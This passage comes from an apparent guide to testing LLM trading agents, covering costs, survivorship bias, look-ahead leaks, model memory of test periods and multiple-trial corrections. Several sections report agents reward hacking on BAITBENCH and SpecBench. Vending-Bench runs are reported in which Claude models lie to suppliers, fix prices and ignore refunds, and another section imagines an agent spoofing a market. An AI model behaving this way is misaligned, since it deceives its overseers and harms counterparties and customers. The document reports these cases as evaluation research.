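$$\text{cost} = 0.05\% + 0.1\times|\text{overnight gap}| + \sigma\sqrt{Q/V}$$

The overnight gap is the percentage change from the close to the next open, $\sigma$ is the stock's daily volatility, $Q$ is the order size and $V$ is the average daily volume. For a stock with 2% volatility and no overnight gap, an order for 0.01% of the day's volume costs 0.07%, while an order for 1%, the largest the benchmark allows, costs 0.25%. Without the last term, a tuned agent could move any amount of money into a small company's stock almost for free.

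Trading costs determine many backtest results. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system of LLM agents that play the staff of a trading firm, in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 before costs to 0.22 after. In Wang's data, GPT-5.6 Luna's headline ratings had some power to predict the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed each day, so a cost of only 2.7 basis points on each purchase or sale would have erased the gain. Of the 14 papers in which Xu and colleagues could assess costs, seven included no information about them.

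Xue measured the effect of fill assumptions by storing an agent's decisions and replaying them through two simulators, one with easy fills and one with harder ones. Running the agent separately in each simulator is less reliable because the model may decide differently the second time. Xue found that decisions matched throughout in only 19.8% of 450 such pairs of runs. The harsher simulator delayed orders, limited their size and charged more for large ones. It lowered the return by 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the total, and the Sharpe ratio by about a fifth. These figures may not apply elsewhere, because the test used 24 days of an artificial rising market, where delays in buying are expensive. An agent that saw the worse fills might also have adapted its decisions.

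The list of stocks is part of the simulator too. Suppose the shares of ten companies fall by half in the tuning year, then five go bankrupt and the other five recover fully. Buying equal amounts of all ten after the fall would break even, since half the purchases double and half lose everything. But if the operator starts from a list of companies that exist today, the five bankrupt ones are missing and the same rule doubles its money in the backtest. This error, called survivorship bias, most improves the scores of settings that buy collapsing shares, so tuning selects them.

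Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann (2008) found in *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* that a closely related bias overstated expected returns by up to 8% a year. Xu and colleagues found no backtest that reconstructed which companies were eligible at each date. One system, FinCon, includes only companies with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined, so news coverage during the test period helps determine which companies are tested.

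Eray Gençay uses a partial remedy in *What survives honest evaluation?*. Every 21 trading days, the simulator selects the 200 most heavily traded stocks using only earlier volume, so hindsight doesn't affect the selection at each date. But the stocks come from a current list of 453, so most companies that disappeared are still missing. Gençay notes that researchers have to buy complete data on them.

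### Agents that write code

An agent that writes its own trading code can introduce these errors. In an early version of *AQuA*, one language model wrote features and another checked them for look-ahead. The first model proposed dividing the volume traded since the open by the day's volume. The code used the full day's volume, which isn't known until the close, but the second model approved it because a ratio of past volumes sounds harmless. If 2 million shares have traded by 11:00 and the ratio is 10%, another 18 million will trade before the close, which suggests that something important is about to happen. The developers concluded that the two models tended to miss the same errors, and they stopped letting the agent write feature code.

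That was an honest mistake. For evidence of how often agents take avoidable shortcuts, we have to look outside trading. *BAITBENCH* tested seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on prediction tasks with artificial tables of numbers. Each agent repeatedly edited a program and scored it on a public test set, using a scoring program it couldn't change. The tasks contained a planted shortcut that worked on the public test set but not on a hidden one.

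In one task, the same people or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so a program could look up each one's usual value instead of predicting it. Two language models acting as judges classified 82.5% of runs on this task as reward hacking, compared with 72.5% when the training data contained near-copies of the test cases and 16.3% when the labels were random, so there was nothing to learn. A trading agent could take a similar shortcut by memorising which stocks rose in the tuning window.

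Reward hacking rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, with an overall rate of 57.1%. Reward hacking was most common, at 70.7%, on the smallest tables, which had 100 rows. This is worrying for trading, where a year of daily data has only about 252 rows. Asking the agents to assess each experiment's validity as they logged it made no difference. Stronger models released since then may have different rates.

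Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared public and private scores on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent could run visible tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The measure of reward hacking is the gap

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

between the shares of tests passed. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's hidden scores were 43 to 48 points lower under each of three search methods. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. In one case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But $\Delta$ is not a rate of cheating, because an unfinished program can also pass simple tests and fail harder ones.

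Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on trading agents. The only direct evidence is a few accidental leaks, such as AQuA's volume ratio and the reused scoring code in AutoScientist-Quant. These show that agents and their developers put look-ahead into code unintentionally, but they don't show how often a trading agent would exploit an error it had noticed.

### Why a holdout misses a simulator error

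*BAITBENCH* and *SpecBench* detect a shortcut by the drop in score on hidden data. This works because their designers made sure the shortcut wouldn't help there. A trading simulator normally runs the same code on the tuning window and the holdout, so an error in that code raises the score on both.

Gençay demonstrated this by planting an oracle, a feature that contains the next day's return. A strategy using it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the design window (2017 to 2021) and 51.5 in the held-out window (2022 to 2025). Holding the stocks in equal amounts gave ratios of 1.15 and 0.60. An operator who trusted the holdout would have concluded that the strategy was getting better.

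Statistical correction didn't help either. The deflated Sharpe ratio estimates the probability that a Sharpe ratio exceeds what the best of the recorded trials would reach by luck. It was 1.00 for the oracle, which is correct in a sense, since the profit wasn't luck. The calculation takes the returns as given, so it can't detect that the simulator produced them with information from the future. Testing more years or stocks has the same weakness if the error affects all of them.

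Smaller leaks are harder to notice than one that produces a Sharpe ratio of 34.7. An error that adds 0.1% a day to an agent whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% raises the annualised Sharpe ratio by about 1.6. That could account for two-thirds of the operator's Sharpe ratio of 2.4, and the same error would add about as much in a backtest of the following year.

### Free code or a fixed vocabulary

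One way to prevent leaks is to let the agent combine approved operations instead of writing code. In Gençay's system, the agent builds a strategy by choosing features and setting their parameters. The available features use only past data, and the system checks each choice immediately. Of 100 strategies that GPT-4.1 proposed this way, 99 were valid. When a model had to write whole strategies without these checks, all 60 attempts failed because they used invalid features or parameters. In Zhang's earlier system, the model wrote Python, which could do things the evaluator hadn't anticipated even though it ran in a restricted environment. The model now fills in a short form with fixed options.

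*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for such limits. A backtest is free of look-ahead if changing future data can't change an earlier decision. Fonseca proves that if the time at which data become available can depend on the data themselves, no program can correctly determine for all code whether it is free of look-ahead. A search can eventually find a leak that exists, but it can't certify that there is none. An automatic check can quickly certify code limited to certain operations, including rolling averages, joins and searches of dated documents, but the result is reliable only if the timestamps are correct.

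The restriction limits what the agent can discover. Zhang's agent could use only a few kinds of price condition and two option structures, and a person would have to write and check new code before it could try anything else. But a fixed set of operations can still express complicated strategies. Gençay rebuilt a human trader's rule system from 84 connected operations, and the rebuilt system gave the same entry and exit signals as the original on every day tested.

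A fixed vocabulary also protects only the part of the system it covers. The simulator can still fill orders at impossible prices or leave out bankrupt companies, and an error in one approved operation affects every strategy that uses it.

An operator who wants the agent to write unrestricted code can instead rerun the code at each decision, on a copy of the data that ends at that moment. AQuA's volume ratio would have failed, because the afternoon's volume wouldn't have been in the file. Rerunning the code is slower, and it works only if the code cannot otherwise access the full data or the scoring program. I would choose it over having a second model review the code.

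### Simulated markets

Some developers test agents in artificial markets, where the other traders are also programs. These markets have no real history to leak, but an agent can exploit the way they work. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a market in which language models trade a dividend-paying stock with one another. Each model has fixed instructions, such as to act as a value investor or follow trends, and keeps to them even when it loses money.

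An agent tuned against traders like these could learn to exploit habits that real traders would drop. In one experiment, a stock pays an average dividend of $1.40 a round and the interest rate is 5%, so the stock is worth $1.40/0.05 = $28. Its price starts at $56, and two of the six traders are optimists. A tuned agent might learn to sell to the optimists at the start of every run, but real buyers who kept losing money would eventually stop buying. This is a prediction, since Lopez-Lira studied traders with fixed prompts.

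Order matching is unrealistic too. Language models respond too slowly for continuous trading, so the market collects each round's orders and matches them at the end. An agent therefore never loses a trade to a faster competitor. Lopez-Lira notes that earlier simulations often left out spreads and partly filled orders.

A profit score also leaves out how the agent made the money. The clearest evidence comes from a simulated vending-machine business created by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model runs the business for a simulated year and the headline score is the average of five runs.

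Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer from a competitor. When it competed against two other models, it was the only one to start price-fixing. In Andon's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models, with less price-fixing and no lies about refunds, but performed worse, so a developer who selected on profit alone would have rejected it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints from customers who were owed refunds.

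The equivalent in a trading simulator would be market manipulation. Lopez-Lira's market shows traders one another's waiting orders and lets them cancel their own. An agent could place a large buy order, wait for the others to raise their bids, sell to them and cancel the order. This is spoofing, which is illegal in the US, but the simulator would count the profit like any other. The operator should record cancelled orders as well as completed trades, and reject any version of the agent that manipulates prices.

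### Five checks before tuning

The operator can start by running an oracle, a test strategy that sees the next day's return, through the simulator. It should earn an implausibly high Sharpe ratio. If it doesn't, the simulator is probably matching trades with the wrong returns. The agent must have no way to use the oracle. Planting smaller leaks is also worthwhile because it shows whether the remaining checks work. Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs, including headlines dated a few hours early.

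As the next check, the operator replaces the prices with random ones that have no upward trend and runs all 100 settings. The best setting will still look good because it is the luckiest of 100, but the average profit before costs should be close to zero. If the average is clearly positive on several random markets, the simulator has an error that creates false profits. Random trades on real prices are a weaker test, because real markets tend to rise. In one of Gençay's experiments, a random portfolio gained 23% over nine years. The random-price test reveals when the simulator lets an agent see the closing price before buying at that day's open. It doesn't reveal the error with evening headlines, because real news has no connection to random prices.

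To catch that error, the operator can change the data after a cutoff day and check that what the agent saw up to that day stays the same. Wang's version takes a recorded run, replaces all prices and headlines after the cutoff with random ones, replays the model's recorded answers, and checks that everything the agent saw up to the cutoff is identical, byte for byte. This needs no new calls to the model, but the choice of day matters. Wang first placed the cutoffs at 30%, 55% and 80% of each period, while the agents decided only every fifth day. None of the 2026 cutoffs fell on a decision day, so the check missed 12 of the 48 planted leaks. With the cutoffs moved to decision days, it caught all 48 and raised no false alarms in 24 clean replays.

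The altered data must also start no later than the assumed trade. If the agent trades at Monday's open, altering data only from Tuesday onward will miss the error that inflated results most in *When Alpha Disappears*. When Zhang and colleagues hid everything after the open in their 2024 test, the faulty version's Sharpe ratio fell by 35 points in the US and 20 in China. Altering the files can't reveal what the model remembers from training, so that needs separate tests.

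Then the operator doubles all the costs. This requires a realistic estimate to start from, ideally from small real orders, because doubling zero changes nothing. Zhang rejected two candidates because they failed at twice a cost that nobody had measured, and now reports the cost at which each strategy would break even. Doubling costs exposes settings that depend on tiny gains from many trades, but it doesn't reliably expose look-ahead. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, the two largest errors still produced far better scores than the correct version at ten times the usual cost.

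Finally, someone should read the largest winning trades, first in a trial run and again in the winning setting after tuning. For each trade, they should note when the information became public, when and at what price the simulator filled the order, and what share of the day's volume the order took. This makes it easy to spot a purchase at 16:00 based on a headline from 16:05. They should rely on the recorded times and prices instead of the agent's explanation, since AQuA's reviewer approved the volume ratio based on what it was meant to measure.

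## Find out what the model remembers of the test period

Even if a simulator hides every price and headline after the simulated date, the language model may have learned the outcome in training. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares traded up about 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 70B only the company's name, the ticker and the date, and asked whether the shares rose or fell on 29 July 2020. The model assigned a probability of 99.99% to "up".

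Training text contains both the news and later articles about its effect on the price, so the model learns the event and the outcome together. In a backtest, an agent built on this model could therefore buy the stock because it recalled the price jump, even if it received the original headline with the correct timestamp.

### Ask the model without giving it data

The simplest test is to ask the model what happened. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks moved over 20-day windows of 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For windows after its training cutoff, the date its training data end, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. Other models recalled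 less of 2022, with correlations of 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B, so operators have to test the model they use.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, asked harder questions, such as Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022. They put 2,000 questions about 2022 and early 2023 to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3. Average accuracy was 85% on prices and 93% on the effects of events. Some of the event questions can be partly guessed, since a model could get half marks for saying that the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank hurt tech stocks. Closing prices are much harder to guess, because an answer got full marks only if it was within 1%.

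A model can remember an outcome without using it to trade. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna for forecasts from the same data with and without the stocks' names, and the names didn't improve them. Gao and colleagues devised a test for whether memory affects forecasts. Their recall question allows three answers: up, down or unknown. They define the strength of recall as

$$L = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$$

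so $L$ is near 1 when the model is sure it knows the outcome and near 0 when it answers "unknown". Separately, the model rates a headline about the company as good (1), neutral (0) or bad (−1). Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, a one-step better rating went with a next-day return that was higher by

$$0.141\% + 0.162\% \times L$$

The ratings therefore predicted returns about twice as well when the model recalled the outcome with high confidence, as we would expect if memory influenced them. The recall answers also predicted returns without any headline, but only on the half of the days with higher $L$. After the model's cutoff of December 2023, $L$ was below 0.0001 for all 7,806 questions.

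The difference could also come from volatility. Models remember dramatic days best, and average recall peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when prices were unusually volatile. The rating has only three values, so a good headline can get the same rating before a 10% jump as before a 1% rise. Ratings would then seem to predict larger returns on memorable days even if the model didn't use its memory to rate headlines. Testing on the period after the cutoff can't settle this, because $L$ hardly varies there. A positive result is a good reason to distrust a backtest, but it doesn't measure how much of the profit came from memory.

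### Tuning can select the prompt that recalls the most

Suppose one of the operator's ten prompts tells the agent to use everything it knows about each company. If the tuning year falls before the model's training cutoff, this instruction may lead the model to recall what later happened to each stock. If it does, profit rises and the search keeps the prompt, even though nobody intended to reward recall. The advantage disappears in live trading because the model has no future outcomes to recall.

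Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, deliberately searched for prompts that activate a model's memory. They collected up to 200 examples from 2005 to 2015, each consisting of a company and a date, where the company's shares moved at least 5% in the 63 trading days after that date. A program called MIPROv2 had a language model propose instructions and scored each one by how often the target model correctly named the direction of the move without any financial data. It kept the instruction that scored best on a held-out fifth of the examples. The same procedure, scored by profit in a past year instead of correct recall, is an ordinary way to tune a trading prompt.

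The search achieved little. For three of the five models, it found no prompt better than the one it started from, a plain instruction to recall the training data and predict the outcome. For Phi-4, it chose a prompt about a corporation in a high-stakes crisis. The paper reports no gain in recall from the new prompts. The experiment shows how a search can reward memory, but how often tuning for profit does this by accident is still unmeasured.

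The evidence is stronger for tuning that changes the model's weights. In *Profit Mirage*, researchers trained two small models further on data about 30 large US stocks from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on the first half of 2022, which falls within that period, rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On unseen data, accuracy fell by about a fifth. The tuning gave the models a memory of the period and also rewarded them for using it.

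The problem remains when the model writes code instead of making trades. A model whose training data covered the 2023 surge in chipmakers' shares can write a rule that favours fast-rising chip stocks. Rerunning the code on data cut off at each decision wouldn't catch this, because the rule uses only past prices.

### Subtract the memory

Li, Wang and Ma use their recall prompt to correct the agent's decisions. For each token (a word or part of a word) that the agent writes, the program runs the model twice, once with the full prompt and data and once with the recall prompt and no data. Each run gives every possible next token a score, and the program combines them:

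$$\text{corrected score} = (1+\alpha)\times\text{score with data} - \alpha\times\text{score from memory}$$

Suppose the only options are "buy" and "sell". With the full prompt, "buy" leads by 1.0, which gives it a probability of 73%. From memory alone, it leads by 3.0. If $\alpha$ is 1, the corrected lead is $2\times 1.0 - 3.0 = -1.0$, and the probability of "buy" falls to 27%. If "buy" had led by only 0.5 from memory, the corrected lead would have been 1.5, making "buy" more likely than before. The correction makes an option less likely only when its lead from memory alone is larger than its lead with the full prompt.

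The program sets $\alpha$ separately for each stock and date. It asks the model to complete a sentence about which way the stock went after that date, and compares the model's confidence with its average confidence about the same stock on 12 other dates. $\alpha$ is above zero only if the model is unusually confident. A belief that stays the same across dates, such as that Nvidia is a strong company, should therefore have little effect. But the program measures confidence, not accuracy, so a false memory can also trigger the correction.

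In one test, the models traded five very large US companies from 2010 to 2020, starting with $100,000 for each. The correction lowered the final value of Qwen2.5-14B's portfolios by 45% on average. Its Nvidia portfolio ended at $237,000 instead of $1,089,000. In 2025, after Qwen's cutoff, the correction didn't change the results for three of the five stocks. A fixed correction of similar strength left Qwen's average score on five general tests almost unchanged, so the lower returns probably weren't just due to general damage to the model. But the fixed correction cut DeepSeek-7B's score on school maths problems by 21 points.

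The size of the fall doesn't measure how much profit came from memory. On six smaller companies, the correction raised the final value of Qwen's portfolios by 6% on average. It also raised Llama 3.1 8B's results on the five large companies, mostly because of Apple. The test used a single run per condition, and a few different trades early on can greatly change an 11-year result.

In a second test, 11 models traded an S&P 500 fund. The correction raised the rank correlation between their 2010–2020 and 2025 Sharpe ratios from 0.78 to 0.85, but excluding Qwen2.5-14B eliminated the improvement. To apply the correction, an operator also needs the model's raw scores for every token, which usually means using an open-weight model.

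### Tell it to forget, or hide the names

Many developers instruct the model to ignore anything after the simulated date. *Summoning the Oracle* tested a strict version of this instruction, which told the models to treat such memories as inaccessible. The rank correlation between the two periods fell from 0.78 to 0.48. The instruction also raised the 2010–2020 Sharpe ratios of seven of the 11 models, although removing a useful memory should lower them. Some of this is probably noise, but the results give an operator no reason to rely on the instruction.

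Replacing the names with placeholders also lowered the correlation, to 0.55. This was a weak test of hiding names, because the prompt still contained the real dates and the models were trading a single index fund.

BlindTrade, from Jeon and Lee's (2026) *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, hides more. It replaces "AAPL" with "STOCK_0026" and removes the names of companies, products and executives from headlines. Language models rate the stocks, and other programs turn the ratings into a portfolio. From January to August 2025, the system had a Sharpe ratio of 1.40, against 0.64 for an S&P 500 fund. A version tested over 2024 and 2025 together had a ratio of 0.69, against 1.06 for the fund. Jeon and Lee never ran the system with real names, so we don't know whether hiding them reduced the models' use of what they remembered. The prompts also still contain the date.

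They did shuffle the system's predictions among the stocks, and the small correlation between predictions and returns disappeared. This shows that the predictions contained some information about returns. But the correlation would disappear whether the system had remembered that information or reasoned its way to a forecast, so the test can't distinguish between the two.

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more careful design, the KTD-Fin benchmark. Agents trade large Chinese stocks using only prices and measures computed from them. They do so under four conditions: real names and dates, only names hidden, only dates hidden, or both hidden. The benchmark also replaces the hidden names and dates in the results of the agent's tools.

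When Zhu and colleagues showed the model Step-3.5-Flash real company names, it bought the drinks company Kweichow Moutai partly because the company was the "liquor leader", which the model couldn't have learned from prices. When they hid names and dates, it gave only numerical reasons. With names but no market data, it still traded, and when the names were hidden too, it kept its money in cash. But the trades based on names alone lost 0.16% in the median run, so the names seem to have prompted opinions about companies more than accurate memories of what their shares did. With research tools, the model's median return was −2.11% when it saw real names and dates and −1.83% when they were hidden, so hiding them changed its reasons much more than its results.

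To check the disguise, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify 200 hidden stocks and dates. The best model included the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model also placed the date within seven trading days in more than 1.5% of cases. These low rates are a good result for a benchmark without news, but headlines would give more clues. An agent can also benefit from what it remembers without identifying the week or the company. In 2020, an S&P 500 fund lost a third of its value in 23 trading days. A model that recognises this crash from the shape of the price chart can predict the rebound that followed.

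When real names raise an agent's return, better stock picking may not be the cause. Wang compared 43 pairs of runs, each with one run that used real names and one that hid them. The runs with real names earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but their beta was 0.21 higher and they did not have significant alphas more often. The real names mainly increased the agents' exposure to the market.

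KTD-Fin separates these effects with a daily regression across all the stocks:

$$r_i = f + \sum_k x_{ik}\lambda_k + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the return on stock $i$, $f$ is the part common to all stocks, $x_{ik}$ is the stock's exposure to style $k$ (such as recent momentum or high volatility), and $\lambda_k$ is that style's return that day. The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to the stock. Adding up each part over an agent's holdings splits its return into market, style and stock selection. These are the results for four of the ten models from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden.

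| Model | Total | Market | Style | Stock selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70% | +42% | +29% | −1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +52% | +35% | +17% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | +37% | +40% | +12% | −15% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24% | +32% | +22% | −78% |

Nine of the ten models lost money on stock selection, so there is little sign that they could pick stocks well once the identities were hidden. We can't tell whether real names would have helped, because only Step-3.5-Flash traded under all four conditions. Separating selection from style doesn't isolate memory either, because recalling that one company did well would raise the selection part and recalling that volatile stocks did well would raise the style part.

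### Change the facts

An agent that relies on memory should make the same decision even when its inputs change. *Profit Mirage* tests this by deleting earnings reports, replacing prices with random ones and altering indicators for ten well-known stocks. Across five trading agents, between 69% (TradingAgents) and 82% (FinMem) of predictions stayed the same.

These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison from an agent that has no memory. An agent that chose "buy" at random 80% of the time and "sell" otherwise would repeat its decision in

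$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$$

of cases. An agent with a strong habit of buying could therefore look much like one reciting the past.

The paper also describes FactFin, a system that selects trading programs partly for changing their decisions when the data change. FactFin repeated only 24% to 34% of its decisions when the data changed. But a search that rewards this measure can also exploit it, since an agent choosing at random among buy, sell and hold repeats itself only a third of the time. A better test changes a fact so that the right response is clear. For example, if the test changes an earnings report from beating forecasts to missing them, the agent should buy less of the stock.

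### Trade after the training cutoff

If the test period starts after the model's training cutoff, the outcomes can't be in the training data, provided the vendor's stated cutoff is correct. The main drawback is that the test period is short, and it gets shorter with each new model because the cutoff moves later. In Wang's benchmark, three of the six models have cutoffs that fall inside the 2026 test period. Live trading avoids the problem, but results accumulate slowly.

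A fall in performance after the cutoff doesn't prove that the earlier results came from memory. *Profit Mirage* tests five agents based on GPT-4o in two periods, the middle of 2021 and the second half of 2024. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, between the two. The market gained 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second, and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower. The paper attributes the drop to memory, but it matched the periods only on the market's overall return. They could still have differed in which stocks rose, how steadily they rose and how long trends lasted.

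Such differences can be large enough to explain the whole fall. Wang's tests included a simple trend-following rule, which has no memory. It returned 67.4% in 2020 and 19.0% in 2026, a drop of 72%, which matches the largest fall in *Profit Mirage*. Performance can also rise after the cutoff. Gao and colleagues found that a headline rating one step better went with a return 0.21% higher before the cutoff and 0.44% higher after it, although memory could have helped only before the cutoff.

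Comparing two models with different training cutoffs over the same periods helps to rule out market changes as an explanation for a difference in performance. Suppose model A's training data run to the end of 2025 and model B's to the end of 2024. If A's Sharpe ratio is 1.0 higher than B's in 2025 but only 0.2 higher in 2026, A's lead was 0.8 larger in the year that only its training data cover. Both models faced the same markets, so memory is a more likely explanation. The models might still suit different kinds of market, so the operator should repeat the comparison with several pairs.

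### Train only on old text

Another approach is to train a model only on text written before the simulated date. Gao and colleagues mention several such models. The largest has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens of text filtered by date. If the dates are right, the model can't know the outcome. But a web page with an old date may contain later edits, and a long backtest needs a series of models, each trained on text up to a different date.

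These models are also much smaller than the ones operators normally deploy, and a good result for a small model is weak evidence of how a larger one would trade. They are more useful as model B in the comparison above, because they are unlikely to remember the test period.

### Compare every setting, not only the winner

The operator can first ask the model what it remembers about the 15 stocks during the tuning year. If its answers are no better than chance, memory is less of a concern. Otherwise, the operator can rerun all 100 settings with names and dates hidden and prices rescaled to start at 100, and see how much each setting's alpha changes.

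If hiding company names barely changes the average setting's Sharpe ratio but cuts the winner's from 2.4 to 1.0, the search has probably favoured settings that help the agent recognise the companies. Some of the loss could be legitimate, because knowing what a company does can help an agent interpret its news. Testing with the real names on data from after the model's training cutoff can help separate the two effects, since general knowledge of the company should still be useful then, but memory of its share price should not. Until then, it is safer to choose the setting using the runs with hidden names, where recall helps less.

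## Count every trial and correct the score for the search

Suppose the simulator has no errors, the model has memorized nothing about the tuning year, and none of the operator's 100 settings trades better than chance. The best of them will probably still look excellent, because some settings will happen to hold the right stocks in the right weeks and the operator keeps the luckiest one.

### How good the luckiest setting looks

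A Sharpe ratio calculated from one year of returns is a noisy estimate. For a setting with no skill, the daily ratio has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{252}$. Annualising multiplies this by $\sqrt{252}$, so the annual ratio has a standard error of about 1. The annual ratio would average zero over many years, but it would be above 1 or below −1 in about a third of them. It would reach 2.4 in only 0.8% of years.

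If the operator had tested one setting and got 2.4, this would be strong evidence of something other than luck. With 100 independent settings, the probability that at least one of them reaches 2.4 by luck is

$$1 - 0.9918^{100} \approx 56\%$$

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the average score of the luckiest trial:

$$E[\text{best}] \approx \frac{K_N}{\sqrt{y}}, \qquad K_N = 0.423\,z\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+0.577\,z\!\left(1-\frac{0.368}{N}\right)$$

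Here $N$ is the number of independent trials without skill, and $y$ is the length of the backtest in years. $z(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$, so $z(0.99)$ is 2.33. The number 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, 0.423 is one minus it, and 0.368 is $1/e$. For 100 trials on one year of data, the formula gives

$$0.423\times 2.33 + 0.577\times 2.68 \approx 2.53$$

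The operator's 2.4 is therefore slightly worse than we would expect from luck alone. The table gives the expected best annual Sharpe ratio for other searches.

| Independent trials without skill | 1 year of data | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.88 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 2.23 | 1.73 |

Trying ten settings is enough to produce, by luck, a ratio that many investors would be happy with. The expected best ratio then grows slowly as more settings are tried, and is only about 1.5 times as high for 10,000 settings as for 100.

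A longer backtest lowers all these figures. To bring the expected best Sharpe ratio of 100 trials down to 1, the operator needs $2.53^2 \approx 6.4$ years of data. Bailey and colleagues calculate that someone with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent settings, or they can expect the best one to reach a ratio of 1 even if all the strategies are worthless. This severely restricts tests of LLM agents, because the period after a model's training cutoff rarely lasts more than a year or two.

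### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Comparing 2.4 with 2.53 ignores the uncertainty in the 2.4. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turn the comparison into a probability, and also correct for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. *What survives honest evaluation?* gives the formula as

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(S-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3 S+\frac{g_4-1}{4}S^2}}\right)$$

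with the luck threshold

$$S_0 = K_N\sqrt{V}$$

$S$ is the winner's Sharpe ratio per observation. With daily data, the operator divides the annual 2.4 by $\sqrt{252}$ and gets 0.151. $T$ is the number of returns, here 252. $K_N$ is the factor from the previous formula, 2.53 for 100 trials. $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all trials, also on the daily scale. The skewness $g_3$ is zero for symmetric returns and negative when the extreme days are mostly losses. The kurtosis $g_4$ is 3 for normal returns and higher when extreme days are more common. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

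Suppose the 100 annual ratios have a variance of 1, as luck would produce, so that $V = 1/252$ and $S_0 = 2.53/\sqrt{252} \approx 0.159$. If the winner's returns are roughly normal, then

$$\text{DSR} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{(0.151-0.159)\times\sqrt{251}}{\sqrt{1+0.5\times 0.151^2}}\right) \approx \Phi(-0.13) \approx 0.45$$

Researchers usually require a score of at least 0.95. To reach that after 100 trials, the winning setting would have needed an annual ratio of about 4.2. If the operator had tried only that setting, the threshold would have been zero and its ratio of 2.4 would have scored 0.99.

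A value of 0.95 doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the setting has skill. That chance also depends on how common skill is among the settings, which nobody knows.

The correction accounts only for luck in the search. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, buying all the stocks in equal amounts scored 0.97 after a search of nine trials, because stocks rose steadily in the tuning period. An operator who wants to test stock picking should therefore apply the formula to the returns left after subtracting the part due to market exposure. The formula also misses hidden losses, because it can use only the skewness in the data. In a crash-free year, the policy with the hidden 40% loss would score about 0.99 even as the best of 100 trials. Nor can the formula detect look-ahead, as the planted oracle showed.

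### What counts as a trial

The formula needs the number of trials and the spread of their scores, so the operator has to record every backtest. Xu and colleagues define a trial by what the researcher could have selected, so every prompt, model, memory length and position limit that the operator backtests counts, including those abandoned after a quick look. If the operator runs the 100 settings with three language models and keeps the best result, that makes 300 trials, and the expected best score on one year of data rises from 2.53 to 2.90.

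Restarting the search doesn't reset the count. If the first 100 settings perform poorly and the operator tries 100 new ones, there have been 200 trials. Choosing the tuning window counts too if the operator tried 2023 and 2024 and kept the year that looked better. Running every setting on both years and ranking the settings by their average score doesn't add trials, because each setting still has only one score.

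Reruns of one configuration all use the same market data, so they can't show whether it did well only because it happened to suit that year. They add to the trial count only if the operator keeps the best single run instead of comparing averages. In the example from Xu and colleagues, with 12 configurations run five times each, the expected best score without skill is 1.66 when choosing among the 12 averages, if they behave like independent trials, and up to 2.35 when choosing among all 60 runs. The true figure for the 60 runs is lower because runs of the same configuration resemble one another.

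The number of trials a paper reports is often a count of repeated runs. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 75 papers that tested a trading system. Of these, 23 reported a number of trials without correcting for it. In 13 of the 23, that number was a count of repeated runs, usually three to five, and the other ten gave the number of candidates or configurations searched. Another seven papers, or 9% of the 75, reported a result corrected for multiple trials. Language models classified the papers, but a script checked each supporting quotation against the paper's text.

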